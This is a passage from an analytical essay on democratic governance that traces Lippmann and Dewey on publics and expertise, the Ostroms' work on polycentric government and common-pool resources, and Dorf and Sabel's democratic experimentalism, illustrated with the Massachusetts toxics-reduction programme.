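In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann went further, arguing that democratic theory expects citizens to be competent to judge every public question, and that no such citizen exists or could exist. He compared the actual citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row. He thought the public could not govern, but could step in during a crisis and support one side, chosen by simple signs such as which party refuses to let anyone examine its claims. In the river case, Lippmann's public would leave the limit on bleach to others, but would side against the mill because it had locked out the inspectors.

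Dewey accepted a lot of this. In a note, he acknowledged that his entire discussion was indebted to both books, and he agreed that the all-competent citizen was an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes his book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Lippmann. Scholars disagree about whether the two men ever had a real debate.

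Dewey began his reply by denying that intelligence is a fixed quantity inside each head. A mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not, because other people's discoveries have passed into the tools and language the mechanic uses. If knowledge about society circulated in the same way, ordinary people could judge public questions much better than they do. Dewey argued that nobody can tell how well they could judge while secrecy and propaganda keep the facts from them.

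This shows that Lippmann's evidence about citizens as they were does not settle what they could become. But the mechanic can see whether an engine runs, while a river policy may take ten years to show results, and even then people will argue about the cause. Dewey had also conceded Lippmann's point about time. Discussing a government nitrate plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, he asked how many voters would have time to study the technical questions even if they could understand them.

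### The shoemaker and the wearer

Dewey's answer was to divide the work between experts and citizens. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He thought experts should investigate and publish the facts but not make policy. In his view, citizens need to be able to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns, but they don't need the skill to do the research.

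Dewey had several arguments against rule by experts. If the masses were as ignorant and fickle as the critics thought, they would hardly submit quietly to government by intellectuals. Experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve and develop private interests. Voting at least forces some discussion beforehand. Dewey liked the politician Samuel Tilden's remark that how a majority forms matters more than the majority itself, because minorities can change the outcome along the way and may win next time.

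The argument about losing touch is the most convincing of these, because it applies even to clever and honest experts. The shoe analogy is less reliable, because people cannot always feel a harm the way they feel a shoe pinch. They may not notice a tasteless poison in their river, for example, and Dewey himself had insisted that people often fail to perceive what is happening to them. In such cases an expert has to discover the problem before citizens can complain, which gives the people who choose what to study a good deal of power over policy. Dewey's division of labour works best when citizens have some say in that choice as well.

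### Policies as hypotheses

Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses, though he did not mean testing them in laboratories. Officials should use general principles as tools of inquiry, observe closely what each policy does, and revise it readily when the results call for it.

Suppose the warden limits how much bleach the mill may release. Ordinarily, she would check whether the mill obeys. Under Dewey's approach, she would also write down what she expects, perhaps that the catch will recover within three seasons, and compare it with what happens. If the mill obeys and the fish don't return, the limit was too loose or the bleach was not the main cause. Either way, the village learns something it could not have learned by arguing about whether regulation is good in general.

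Dewey mainly objected to that last kind of argument. He complained that convinced individualists and collectivists decide in advance what to do about everything, so they never have to investigate particular problems. He also warned against expecting social science to yield fixed laws. Once people understand how business cycles work, for example, they will try to dampen them, and the cycles will change.

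Two difficulties remain. Officials who announced a policy as the right answer are unlikely to welcome proof that it failed, and Dewey largely left it to later writers to design institutions that would make them revise it. The second difficulty is that some trials cannot be undone. If the warden's first limit is too loose and the last spawning fish die, a stricter limit won't bring them back. Dewey counted irreparable harm among the reasons for a public to act, but his account of policies as hypotheses doesn't explain how cautious an experimenter should be when the experiment itself could cause such harm.

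### A Great Community and small ones

Dewey called the world of steam, electricity and distant markets the Great Society. Its members depended on one another but did not understand how, so it was not yet a community. It would become a Great Community when people everywhere could learn about the effects of their joint activities and discuss them. This would take free social research, published quickly enough to bear on current decisions, and newspapers that made it as gripping as a good novel. He thought people would ignore a daily edition of a sociology journal, so artists had to help present the findings.

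Dewey thought even this would not be enough. He wrote that "Democracy must begin at home, and its home is the neighborly community". He thought lasting attachments grow between people who deal with each other in person, and he doubted that anyone could care effectively about distant peoples without understanding their neighbours. He also thought that printed information only becomes real public opinion once people have talked it over. So he wanted both wide inquiry and local discussion, because a village alone cannot find out what farms in three counties are doing to its river, and a national report on fertilizer will go unread unless people in villages discuss it.

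Some reformers of Dewey's day wanted to organize politics by occupation instead of by place, an idea that resembles later proposals. Dewey agreed that work creates strong ties, but he expected organizations of people who never meet to reproduce the problems they were meant to solve. The same doubt applies to publics made up of strangers online.

It is harder to see how neighbourhoods could regain the importance Dewey wanted for them, since the forces that had weakened them were still growing. He pointed to some hopeful signs but declined to make a prediction. He also acknowledged that his conditions for an effective public were necessary but might not be sufficient.

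### Planning in the 1930s

By 1927, Dewey had for some time wanted more than small groups and modest experiments, though readers who stop at his work of that year can easily miss this. In *The Social Possibilities of War* (1918), he argued that wartime control of finance, food and industry had revealed how little democracy there was in much of national life, and had also created arrangements that could help to bring about "democratic integrated control".

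The Depression made Dewey more insistent that social inquiry requires action. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had accused him of overestimating education and ignoring class conflict. Dewey replied in *Intelligence and Power* that collecting facts could never produce social knowledge without action to control social processes, "in other words, a planned economy". This follows from his view of policies as hypotheses. If people learn about society by acting on it and watching the results, they will learn little about an economy that nobody is trying to direct.

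Dewey gives his fullest account of how private economic power limits liberty in *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935). He argued that early liberals understood that rulers will abuse power unless someone checks them, but failed to see that the private owners of factories and banks could do the same. A worker may be legally free to refuse a job and still have no real choice. Dewey concluded that liberty for most people required "social control of economic forces", and that organized social planning was now the only way to achieve it.

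Dewey thought change would be gradual but had to follow an inclusive plan, and he dismissed attempts to deal with one abuse at a time. In 1927 he had called the improvement of debate, discussion and persuasion *the* problem of the public. He now thought discussion could not be relied on to produce comprehensive plans, and asked for something closer to scientific method and "the engineering mind". He still rejected violence, and wanted conflicts of interest brought into the open, where people could, for example, judge the claims of arms manufacturers against those of everyone else. He suggested that bodies representing producers and consumers could supplement parliaments.

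By 1939, Stalin and Hitler were both running planned economies of a sort, so Dewey had good reason to say more carefully what he meant by planning. *The Economic Basis of the New Society* distinguishes a planned society, whose rulers impose and enforce a blueprint from above, from a continuously planning one, which keeps working out its aims through cooperation and changes them as it learns. The essay also calls for workers to have more control over their own industries, so that they understand what they are doing and care about its results. *Creative Democracy*, another essay from that year, makes the related point, in more personal terms, that democracy means trusting the process of shared experience more than any particular result.

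Lippmann had meanwhile become a critic of planning. In *Planning in an Economy of Abundance* (1937), he argued that planning works in wartime because there is one definite purpose, supplying an army of known size, and consumers have to take what the ration allows. In peacetime, people want different things and keep changing their minds. This is a serious objection to Dewey's hopes from 1918. Letting planners revise their aims answers part of it, but a country with limited steel still has to choose between tractors and cars, and Dewey's distinction offers no method for choosing.

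Dewey objected to central coordination when nobody could revise its aims or when its experts never heard from the people affected. He did not object to its scale. In 1927 he had called his theory neutral about how much the state should do, and had found nothing sacred in a church, a union, a company or a family. He said that the existence of many groups was a fact and set no limit to government. A national planning board could satisfy him if it published its forecasts, listened to unions and consumers, and changed its targets when they failed. His objections would still apply to ten independent agencies with fixed targets and closed meetings.

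Dewey's experimental method gives a better reason for having several centres than the one he gave in 1935. If a whole country follows one plan, nobody can see what a different plan would have done, whereas two regions that try different limits on fertilizer can compare the effects on their rivers. Dewey seems to have moved some way towards this view. At the end of *Freedom and Culture* (1939), he wrote that American democracy could serve the world only by showing that "plural, partial, and experimental methods" work.

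## The Ostroms on polycentric government and shared resources, 1961 to 2012

Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as trials, and governments learn more when several places run different trials at once. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, married political scientists at Indiana University, spent half a century studying places that already worked roughly this way.

Writers who cite "Ostrom" on polycentric governance often treat two bodies of work as one. In the earlier work, the Ostroms asked whether a metropolitan area with dozens of separate governments is worse off than one with a single government. In the later work, Elinor Ostrom asked how people who share a fishery or a canal keep from ruining it. Evidence on one question doesn't automatically apply to the other. For example, a village that looks after its forest well may have one council making all the decisions, in which case its success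 would not show that several decision-making centres are better than one.

### Gargantua and its critics

In the 1950s, many American experts on city government thought that metropolitan areas had too many governments. A resident might live under a city, a county, a state and several special districts, all with different boundaries. Reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the governments. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren noted that "Gargantua" was one name for the single dominant government the reformers had in mind. They called the existing patchwork polycentric, meaning that it had many centres of decision that were formally independent of one another.

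They left open whether the governments worked as a system or ignored one another. To find out, one would check whether the governments competed, signed contracts, ran joint projects and had somewhere to take their disputes.

A hypothetical town of 8,000 people might run its own police patrols, pay the county to test blood samples and buy water from the city next door. If the water runs brown, the town can sue the city or find another supplier. A neighbourhood of the same size inside the city gets all these services from one government and has no contract that it could cancel if they were poor.

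In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom traced the word to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose essays appeared as *The Logic of Liberty* in 1951. Polanyi described two ways of organizing a task that involves many people. In one, a superior gives orders to subordinates. In the other, everyone acts independently and adjusts to everyone else within a general system of rules. Judges work the second way when each decides cases in light of what other judges have decided.

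Vincent Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected those shared rules. They matter because, if they were not required, five warlords in a valley who are formally independent, watch one another closely and sometimes strike deals would count as a polycentric system.

By 1972 Vincent Ostrom's definition of a polycentric political system also required that no office have the final monopoly on legitimate force and that officials obey the law themselves. He thought Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had worked out how to build such a system through federalism and the separation of powers. He did not think power could ever be equal, since laws do not enforce themselves and somebody has to be able to punish people who break them. He also allowed that a mostly centralized country can have polycentric parts and that a mostly polycentric one can have centralized parts.

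Vincent Ostrom expected a polycentric system to be efficient only if each government's territory roughly matched the area its services affected, governments cooperated where they could all gain, and they had some way to settle their conflicts.

Critics called polycentric government a market model and rejected it because markets are bad at supplying public goods. Vincent Ostrom agreed about markets, but he had meant only that governments compete and make contracts somewhat as firms do, while citizens still pay for the services together.

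### Patrol cars and crime laboratories

Reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones, expecting the large ones to be cheaper and better. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this, starting in Indianapolis, by comparing neighbourhoods that were similar except for who policed them. Some were small independent communities with their own police, and others relied on a big-city department.

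A Chicago study compared three independent Black communities with two Black neighbourhoods served by the city's police, using data from October 1970, according to the Ostrom Workshop's *Subject bibliography on police studies*. Chicago spent far more, but residents of the small communities "received the same or higher levels of services", according to Ostrom, as quoted by GEO, a website on cooperative economics.

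Her team also analyzed a 1966 survey of 2,000 residents in 109 cities. Larger cities spent more, but higher spending was not associated with better ratings from residents. In St. Louis, residents rated the larger, more expensive departments lower, according to Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom's early work tells us about defunding the police*. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Ostrom reported that in all these studies, no large centralized department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods on the range of measures used.

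Large units did better at some things, so the police studies don't show that smaller is always better. When Ostrom and her colleagues extended the work to 80 metropolitan areas, they separated services that the public receives directly, such as patrol, from services that support the police, such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Metropolitan areas got more from the same resources when many departments ran patrols and only a few ran the radio systems and laboratories. This is probably because a patrol officer benefits from knowing a few streets well, while a laboratory's equipment costs much the same whether it serves one town or thirty.

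The results on police quality relied heavily on residents' opinions. The civic scholar Peter Levine carefully describes the main finding as a fall in the quality of policing after consolidation "as defined by citizens". People in a small town may think well of the police because they know the officers by name, which has some value but isn't the same as having fewer burglaries. The comparisons also cannot rule out that communities that stayed independent were easier to police for some other reason.

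Later attempts to spread community policing across the United States were generally ineffective. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) accepts this and blames the way federal, state and local agencies manoeuvred around one another. A related working paper, *The Relevance of the Municipality Debate for the Solution of Collective Action Problems*, also blames perverse incentives from federal policy. These explanations may be right, but they don't clear polycentric government of blame, because the federal agencies are among its centres. Having many centres can be a safeguard, but it is also a risk if money from one can spoil the work of another.

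### Resources that people use up together

When officers make a street safe, one resident's safety does not use up another's. Fish are different, and it is also hard to keep people from catching them, which makes a fishery a common-pool resource. Elinor Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, applied the term to man-made resources as well as natural ones. In the 1970s, she and Vincent had used these two features to sort goods into four types:

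| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, clothing | Toll goods: theatres, daycare centres |

Both features are matters of degree. Knowledge counts as a public good, which matters when people call data or AI models a commons.

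Elinor Ostrom's earliest research, on an aquifer on the California coast, combined her interests in polycentric government and shared resources. So many water producers were pumping from the aquifer that sea water was getting in. Private companies and cities met in a water association, faced each other in court and eventually went to the legislature and the voters to create a special district to refill it. The aquifer was a common-pool resource with many centres of decision. Most of the cases she studied later were smaller and simpler.

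A common-pool resource can belong to a government, a company, a village or nobody. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders adding animals to an open pasture that nobody owned until they destroyed it. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or a government could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) argued that users can also build stable institutions of their own, under certain conditions.

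The danger Hardin described is real all the same, and the game that Ostrom used in her laboratory shows why. Suppose eight people each have ten hours a day to divide between a factory and a fishery. The factory pays 5 cents an hour. Fishing pays 23 cents an hour, minus a quarter of a cent for every hour that anybody spends fishing that day. (Ostrom's players invested tokens instead of hours, but the payoffs are hers.)

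| Hours each person fishes | Total hours fished | Pay per hour of fishing | Each person's earnings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50 cents |
| 5 | 40 | 13 cents | 90 cents |
| 8 | 64 | 7 cents | 66 cents |
| 10 | 80 | 3 cents | 30 cents |

The group earns the most when its members fish for 36 hours in total, which gives each person about 91 cents. Five hours each is nearly as good. But if one person then switches to all ten hours, she earns about $1.18, a gain of 27.5 cents, while the other seven drop to about 84 cents each, a combined loss of about 44 cents. Everyone has the same incentive to fish longer until all eight are fishing eight hours each. At that point, if only one person goes back to five hours, she earns 64 cents instead of 66. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

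### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested what people do in this situation. The title responds to Thomas Hobbes's view that promises are worthless unless someone has the power to enforce them. Eight players at computer terminals had either 10 or 25 tokens each per round. The larger endowment made overuse worse because each player had more to put into the shared resource.

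Ostrom's 1999 article gives the yields as percentages. Each percentage is the players' gain from the shared resource, beyond what their tokens would have earned elsewhere, as a share of the largest possible gain. All the games with fines used 25 tokens.

| What the players could do | Ten tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Play without talking | 37% | –3% |
| Talk face to face before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
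| Fine one another, without talking | – | 39% before the cost of fines |
| Talk once, then fine one another | – | 85% before the cost of fines, 69% after |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | – | 93% |
| Turn down the chance to agree on fines | – | 56% |

Most players kept their promises, although standard theory predicted that talking would make no difference because a promise in this game binds nobody. In the ten-token games, players invested more than they had agreed only 19 times out of 368. They could see when the total was too high but not who was responsible, so they scolded the unknown culprit. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring the total back down.

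Fines alone worked badly. Players had to pay to fine someone, and theory predicted that nobody would, but they often did, mainly to punish people who invested heavily. Some players who had been fined then took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of having fined them. Once Ostrom and her colleagues subtracted the fines and the fees for imposing them, the improvement disappeared.

The groups that chose their own fines did best and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. Only six groups had the choice, though, and the four that took it may have been more cooperative to begin with. The benefit of choosing one's own rules is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 93 and 56 percent.

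An experiment in Colombia by Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues avoids this problem, because the villagers did not pick their own treatment. People who depended on local forests played a similar game in which they chose how long to spend gathering wood. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while in five others the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a one in 16 chance of inspection and a private penalty. Those under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk.

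Later experiments mostly confirm that talk matters more than punishment. Ostrom worked on one in which players steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens, and its main result was that communication worked better than penalties (*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, 2010). In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) studied contributions to a shared good. They found that agreements between players helped considerably, but that letting players punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yields, whether or not they could also make agreements.

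*Covenants before the swords* also reports benefits from early communication, but finds limits to self-governance in groups whose members differ. Those limits are a warning for plural technology, which aims at cooperation among people who differ. Ostrom's players were eight people in one room with identical payoffs, so we should not expect the same yields from thousands of strangers with conflicting interests.

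### Eight principles and a lobster fishery

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom at first hoped to find the particular rules that worked. She and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies of shared resources and coded the most detailed ones. They found 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. None was consistently associated with success. In 1988 she gave up the search and looked instead for broader features that the long-lived arrangements shared and the failures lacked.

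Elinor Ostrom called the eight features she found "design principles". She later wondered whether "best practices" would have confused fewer people, since the fishers and farmers had not followed any such list.

Ostrom's account of lobster fishing in Maine, which draws on the anthropologist James Acheson's fieldwork, can illustrate the principles, though she did not set it out that way:

1. **Clear boundaries.** People know who may use the resource and where it ends. To catch lobsters, someone has to join a "harbor gang", the group that fishes from one harbour, and may then set traps only in that gang's traditional waters.
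2. **Rules that fit the place, and costs that match benefits.** Gangs have somewhat different fishing rules along different parts of the coast. Chhattis Mauja, an irrigation system in Nepal, shows the matching of costs and benefits better. A branch canal with a right to 5/177 of the water has to supply 5/177 of the labour and gets five of the 177 votes.
3. **A say in the rules.** Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. In the 1990s, Maine set up zones with elected councils, which decide matters such as trap limits and fishing hours.
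4. **Monitoring.** The users, or people accountable to them, watch both the resource and how much everyone takes. Lobster fishers check one another's traps so closely that the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 of them, and the six also policed every other fishery.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders. Someone who finds a trap in the wrong place ties a rope around it as a warning. If the owner leaves the trap there, other fishers are likely to destroy it.
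6. **Quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts.** The gangs fit this principle least well. They usually answer an incursion by secretly destroying the intruders' gear, which is quick and cheap but gives nobody a hearing.
7. **Recognition by government.** Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules. The state did not limit the number of lobster fishers, because the gangs already did.
8. **Nested layers.** When a resource is part of something larger, governance has several levels. Above the gangs are the zone councils, an informal council of councils and the state, whose laws protect breeding lobsters along the whole coast. Fishers must return any female carrying eggs after cutting a V-shaped notch in her shell, and whoever catches her next must return her too.

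Ostrom's discussion of the Maine lobster fishery suggests that she did not want communities to manage without government. In the late 1920s, lobster stocks were very low and many fishers were ignoring the rules. The state backed up local enforcement in several ways, including threats to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s the stocks had recovered. Ostrom also points to strong statistical evidence that the territories of the fishers' gangs help to conserve lobsters. It is harder to tell how much of the good catches of the 1990s came from the rules and how much from nature.

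### How the principles have held up

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás scored 91 studies from one, for evidence strongly against the principles, to five, for evidence strongly in favour. The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so support for the principles was stronger in the studies that used collected data.

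They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and recorded which principles were present. Most cases lacked information about some of the principles, so the number of cases varies from row to row. The last column shows the number of cases that support a principle (successes with it and failures without it) divided by the number that count against it.

| Principle | Successes with / without | Failures with / without | Ratio |
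|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 / 2 | 8 / 22 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 2.2 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 5.0 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 10.0 |
| Users help to make the rules | 20 / 6 | 7 / 16 | 2.8 |
| Monitors present | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 | 11.7 |
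| Graduated sanctions | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 / 2 | 8 / 6 | 3.2 |
| Recognition by government | 28 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 2.2 |
| Nested layers | 27 / 4 | 13 / 7 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Having monitors who answer to the users has the strongest support, much stronger than simply having monitors. Nested layers, the principle closest to polycentric governance, has the weakest. It was present in 13 of the 20 failures, and it is the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Anyone who cites the design principles as proof that polycentric governance works is therefore relying on the principle with the least support.

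The review shows which features are associated with success, but not whether they cause it. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, because villagers tended to hire guards once their forest was already in poor condition. Cox and colleagues were at Ostrom's university, and she commented on their manuscript. They took some care to limit bias by having two people score each study and using the lower score when the two disagreed.

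Critics have complained most often about boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, so fixed boundaries around each group would hinder them. These critics want rules that allow boundaries to move, but they don't want the land open to everyone. Such rules would suit plural technology better than Ostrom's original wording, because groups in plural technology overlap by design.

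Critics also say the list leaves too much out, and Cox and colleagues agree. None of the eight principles covers the effects of markets, for example. Fishing communities near markets in Papua New Guinea had probably overfished their most valuable species. A market can raise the price of a fish and give people other ways to earn a living, so that they depend less on the fishery and have less reason to protect it.

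Cox and colleagues proposed splitting each of the principles on boundaries, fit and monitoring into two parts, and Ostrom adopted the change. Cox and colleagues also recommended reading the principles as probabilistic: a community that meets all of them is more likely to succeed, but not certain to.

### What several centres need

Ostrom did not think handing everything to local groups would work, and in 1999 she listed what could go wrong. Some groups never organize, and others choose bad rules and lose the resource. A local elite may run things for its own benefit. People may exclude outsiders based on race or ancestry instead of trustworthiness. Groups may cling to old rules, lack scientific knowledge or raid one another's territory for years. A group that controls only part of a large resource may see no point in limiting its own use while its neighbours take what they like.

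Her remedy was a polycentric system, in which citizens can organize several authorities at different scales, each with real independence within a limited area of responsibility. The users of a fishery would make at least some of its rules. Larger governments would provide what small groups find hard to provide themselves, such as courts, protection of individual rights and research stations. Because the units would overlap, people in one place could hear what had worked in another and try it.

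The salmon fisheries of Washington State show why help from a higher level of government can matter. In the 1970s, a federal court upheld century-old treaties that gave Indian tribes a right to half the fish passing through their normal fishing areas. The federal system was strong enough to make the state obey, so the state had to manage the salmon together with 21 tribes. Each group could agree to strict conservation because the state's involvement assured it that the others were doing the same. The tribes also looked after their own particular stocks of fish, while the earlier centralized system had lumped species together and neglected the rivers where salmon breed. Ostrom thought the new arrangement worked much better.

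Information about what others take from a shared resource matters as much as enforcement. In laboratory games, groups that can talk but see little of what their members take find it harder to make rules that work. Users of a real resource often learn this information easily, for example by meeting at the same canal every morning. Groups who never see each other's dealings would need someone to publish them, and would have to trust whoever did.

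Ostrom warned repeatedly against panaceas, meaning single remedies for every case. She had seen governments nationalize forests that villagers were managing tolerably well, and then fail to pay for guards. The old rules lost their legal force, so in practice the forests were open to everyone. But she was just as doubtful about privatizing everything or decentralizing by decree. When governments handed over forests without informing local officials and users, previously stable forests sometimes began to disappear.

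A comparison of 163 forests supports Elinor Ostrom's caution. Foresters rated 76 government-protected forests no denser, on average, than 87 public, private and communal forests with various uses. A forest's official designation mattered less than whether the rules suited the place, whether people monitored the forest and whether users thought the arrangement fair.

She also had a mathematical reason for doubting that any planner could work out the best rules in advance. She divided the rules of any shared resource into seven kinds. Even if each kind allowed only five possible changes, a planner would have to compare more than 75,000 combinations, and their effects would differ from place to place. So she treated every new rule as an experiment that might fail. A central government that tries one rule everywhere risks a very large failure, while many local groups can try different rules and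 copy the ones that work. This advantage depends on groups learning from each other and on mistakes staying local.

### Unequal power, duplication and scale

Unequal power is the most serious problem for polycentric governance. Only people who can afford to move can leave a badly run town. A poor community with its own police department has only its own taxes to pay for it. Ostrom's Chicago study showed how much such communities could do with very little money, but that is no reason to leave them with so little. Even when a group has a council, a few powerful families or outside officials may make the real decisions. Several critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss had seen this happen in development projects.

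Ostrom replied that a larger government can step in against local tyrants and protect everyone's rights. This is sometimes true, but it depends on the larger government being fairer than the smaller one, which the structure of a polycentric system does not guarantee. The system does give people a second place to complain, which a single government does not.

Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor thought Ostrom's successful groups had something more basic in common, their members' vulnerability to one another. Cox and colleagues also report this criticism. A lobster fisher who cheats, for example, still has to moor in the same harbour the next day. If this mutual vulnerability is what makes Ostrom's principles work, they will do less to restrain a powerful company that hardly needs its neighbours.

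Across the 80 metropolitan areas, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues rarely found two police departments providing the same service to the same people, which counters the charge that many centres duplicate each other's work. Vincent Ostrom made the related point that the FBI and a town's police do not duplicate each other's work just because both investigate crimes. Elinor Ostrom later argued that some duplication is useful, since several groups working on one problem are less likely to make the same mistake. Her argument applies to trying out rules, where an extra attempt requires few resources, and would be a poor reason to build a second crime laboratory.

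The evidence for the design principles is weakest for large systems, because nearly all the cases behind them are communities managing one resource or a few closely related ones. Cox and colleagues thought several of the principles, such as sharing costs fairly and settling conflicts, might plausibly apply to larger systems, but they had not tested this. *Multilevel Governance and Cross-Scale Coordination for Natural Resource Management*, in The Wealth of the Commons, explains why it is hard to match a government to the scale of a problem. Authority is tied to political boundaries and terms of office, so officials who plan for the next election may be in charge of a forest that takes a century to grow.

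In her last years, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should start cutting greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a global treaty. Local action can bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, and can show others what is possible. But the atmosphere is the hardest kind of common-pool resource to manage, because nobody can keep anyone else from using it and a city that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. In her 1999 list, Ostrom had noted that people who cannot exclude others from a large resource have little incentive to limit their own use. For the atmosphere, there is also no larger government to call on.

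## Democratic experimentalism after Dewey, from 1998

Elinor Ostrom expected many local trials to work better than one national plan, provided that people in one place learned what had happened in another. Democratic experimentalism is a design for government that requires this learning. Local bodies choose their own methods and in return must report their results to a centre that compares them.

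John Dewey never drew up a design for democratic experimentalism, though writers often credit him with one. In *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism* (2012), Ralston recounts a complaint by Dewey's younger colleague John Herman Randall that Dewey offered fine generalities about cooperative intelligence instead of explaining how to extend people's political skill. Dewey conceded, in a passage that Ralston quotes elsewhere, that he had done "little or nothing" about this, though he called it "the heart of the problem". The law professors Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel supplied a design in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), 46 years after Dewey's death.

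### One round of the cycle

Dorf and Sabel thought that detailed national rules fit badly in most places and soon go out of date. They also thought that simply handing power to towns would leave each town unable to tell whether it was doing well. They proposed a cycle, which can be illustrated by expanding one of their examples, a bus service.

Congress sets a broad goal, such as getting more people to work by bus, and gives towns money to pursue it. Each town decides how to spend the money. Its officials consult riders, who know when their shifts end, and people living beside a proposed stop, who will be the first to worry about crime there. In return for this freedom, the town must publish its aims and report figures that others can compare with their own.

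A federal agency then compares the town with similar ones. Suppose it finds that another town carries twice as many riders for the same money by timing its buses to hospital shifts. The first town has to copy this or give a good reason not to. After a few rounds, the agency may notice that counting riders rewards towns for neglecting remote estates, and change the measure. Congress may also change the goal.

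Voters can use the same comparisons to judge their officials. Courts check that the experiments stay within the law, and someone who thinks her town is violating her rights can point to another town that reaches the same goal without violating them.

*Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) calls the centre "facilitative and supportive, not directive", which understates its considerable power to attach conditions to funding and turn the best local methods into binding rules.

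### Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts

Dorf and Sabel's fullest environmental example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. The state aimed to halve the toxic waste from its factories. Large users of listed chemicals must report each year how much they use, waste, release and ship in products. Every two years they must also write a plan that identifies ways to use less and shows which would save money, but they don't have to carry it out. A state-certified planner must approve each plan, and officials audit only a few a year.

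Several bodies share the centre's work. An institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell trains planners and studies safer methods, while a separate office gives firms confidential advice. People who see many factories can tell one firm what worked at another. A council of senior officials reviews the programme and can suggest changes.

Between 1990 and 1995, toxic chemical use in Massachusetts fell by 20 percent and toxic waste by 30 percent, after adjustment for output. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) reports that waste halved within the programme's first decade. The department has also tracked a consistent set of industries and chemicals since 2007, and the firms reported that their output had risen 63 percent by 2024.

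| Change from 2007 to 2024 | Actual | Adjusted for output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic chemicals used | –53% | –71% |
| Toxic waste generated | –33% | –59% |
| Released at the site | –74% | –84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal | +6% | –35% |

One company, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of the chemicals used in 2007 and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Without it, the actual fall in use would have been at most about 37 percent. There is also no control group. A federal law has made factories disclose their toxic releases since the 1980s, and Dorf and Sabel report that disclosure alone spurred reductions, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

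Better evidence for the design comes from a survey in which 86 percent of responding firms said they would keep planning even if the law stopped requiring it. This suggests that the requirement led managers to savings they had overlooked. Later evidence of this kind is less independent. For its 2009 evaluation, which it describes in *Program Assessments*, the institute in Lowell drew on surveys and interviews with firms, but it was also helping to run the programme.

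The Massachusetts programme is more experimental than democratic. Experts write the plans and other experts approve them. Citizens can read the published figures and sue a firm that fails to report, but they have a much smaller role than the bus riders in Dorf and Sabel's model.

### What came from Dewey and what came from Toyota

Dorf and Sabel took from Dewey the idea that inquiry starts when experience upsets a habit, and that people revise their aims as well as their methods as they inquire. They took their practical methods from business. Simon (2012), in *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy*, describes a Toyota assembly line on which any worker who finds a defective part can pull a cord to stop production. A team then asks why the defect occurred, why that cause occurred, and so on through about five steps, before rewriting the procedure.

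Simon says that such practices developed independently of Dewey, whose own ideas "peter out" when it comes to specific design. Tushnet's *Reflections on Democratic Experimentalism in the Progressive Tradition* (2012) suggests a more direct line of descent through the administrative law of Dewey's day. Both could be right, since lawyers who had inherited Dewey's outlook may have recognized it in the practices of a car factory.

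According to Simon, the role Dewey most emphasized for central government was organizing knowledge and protecting the conditions for inquiry. Dorf and Sabel added a bargain in which a town gets its freedom only by reporting comparable results and defending its choices against better ones elsewhere. Unlike the lobster fishers of one Maine harbour, who could ignore what the next harbour had learned, these towns had to take account of what other towns had learned.

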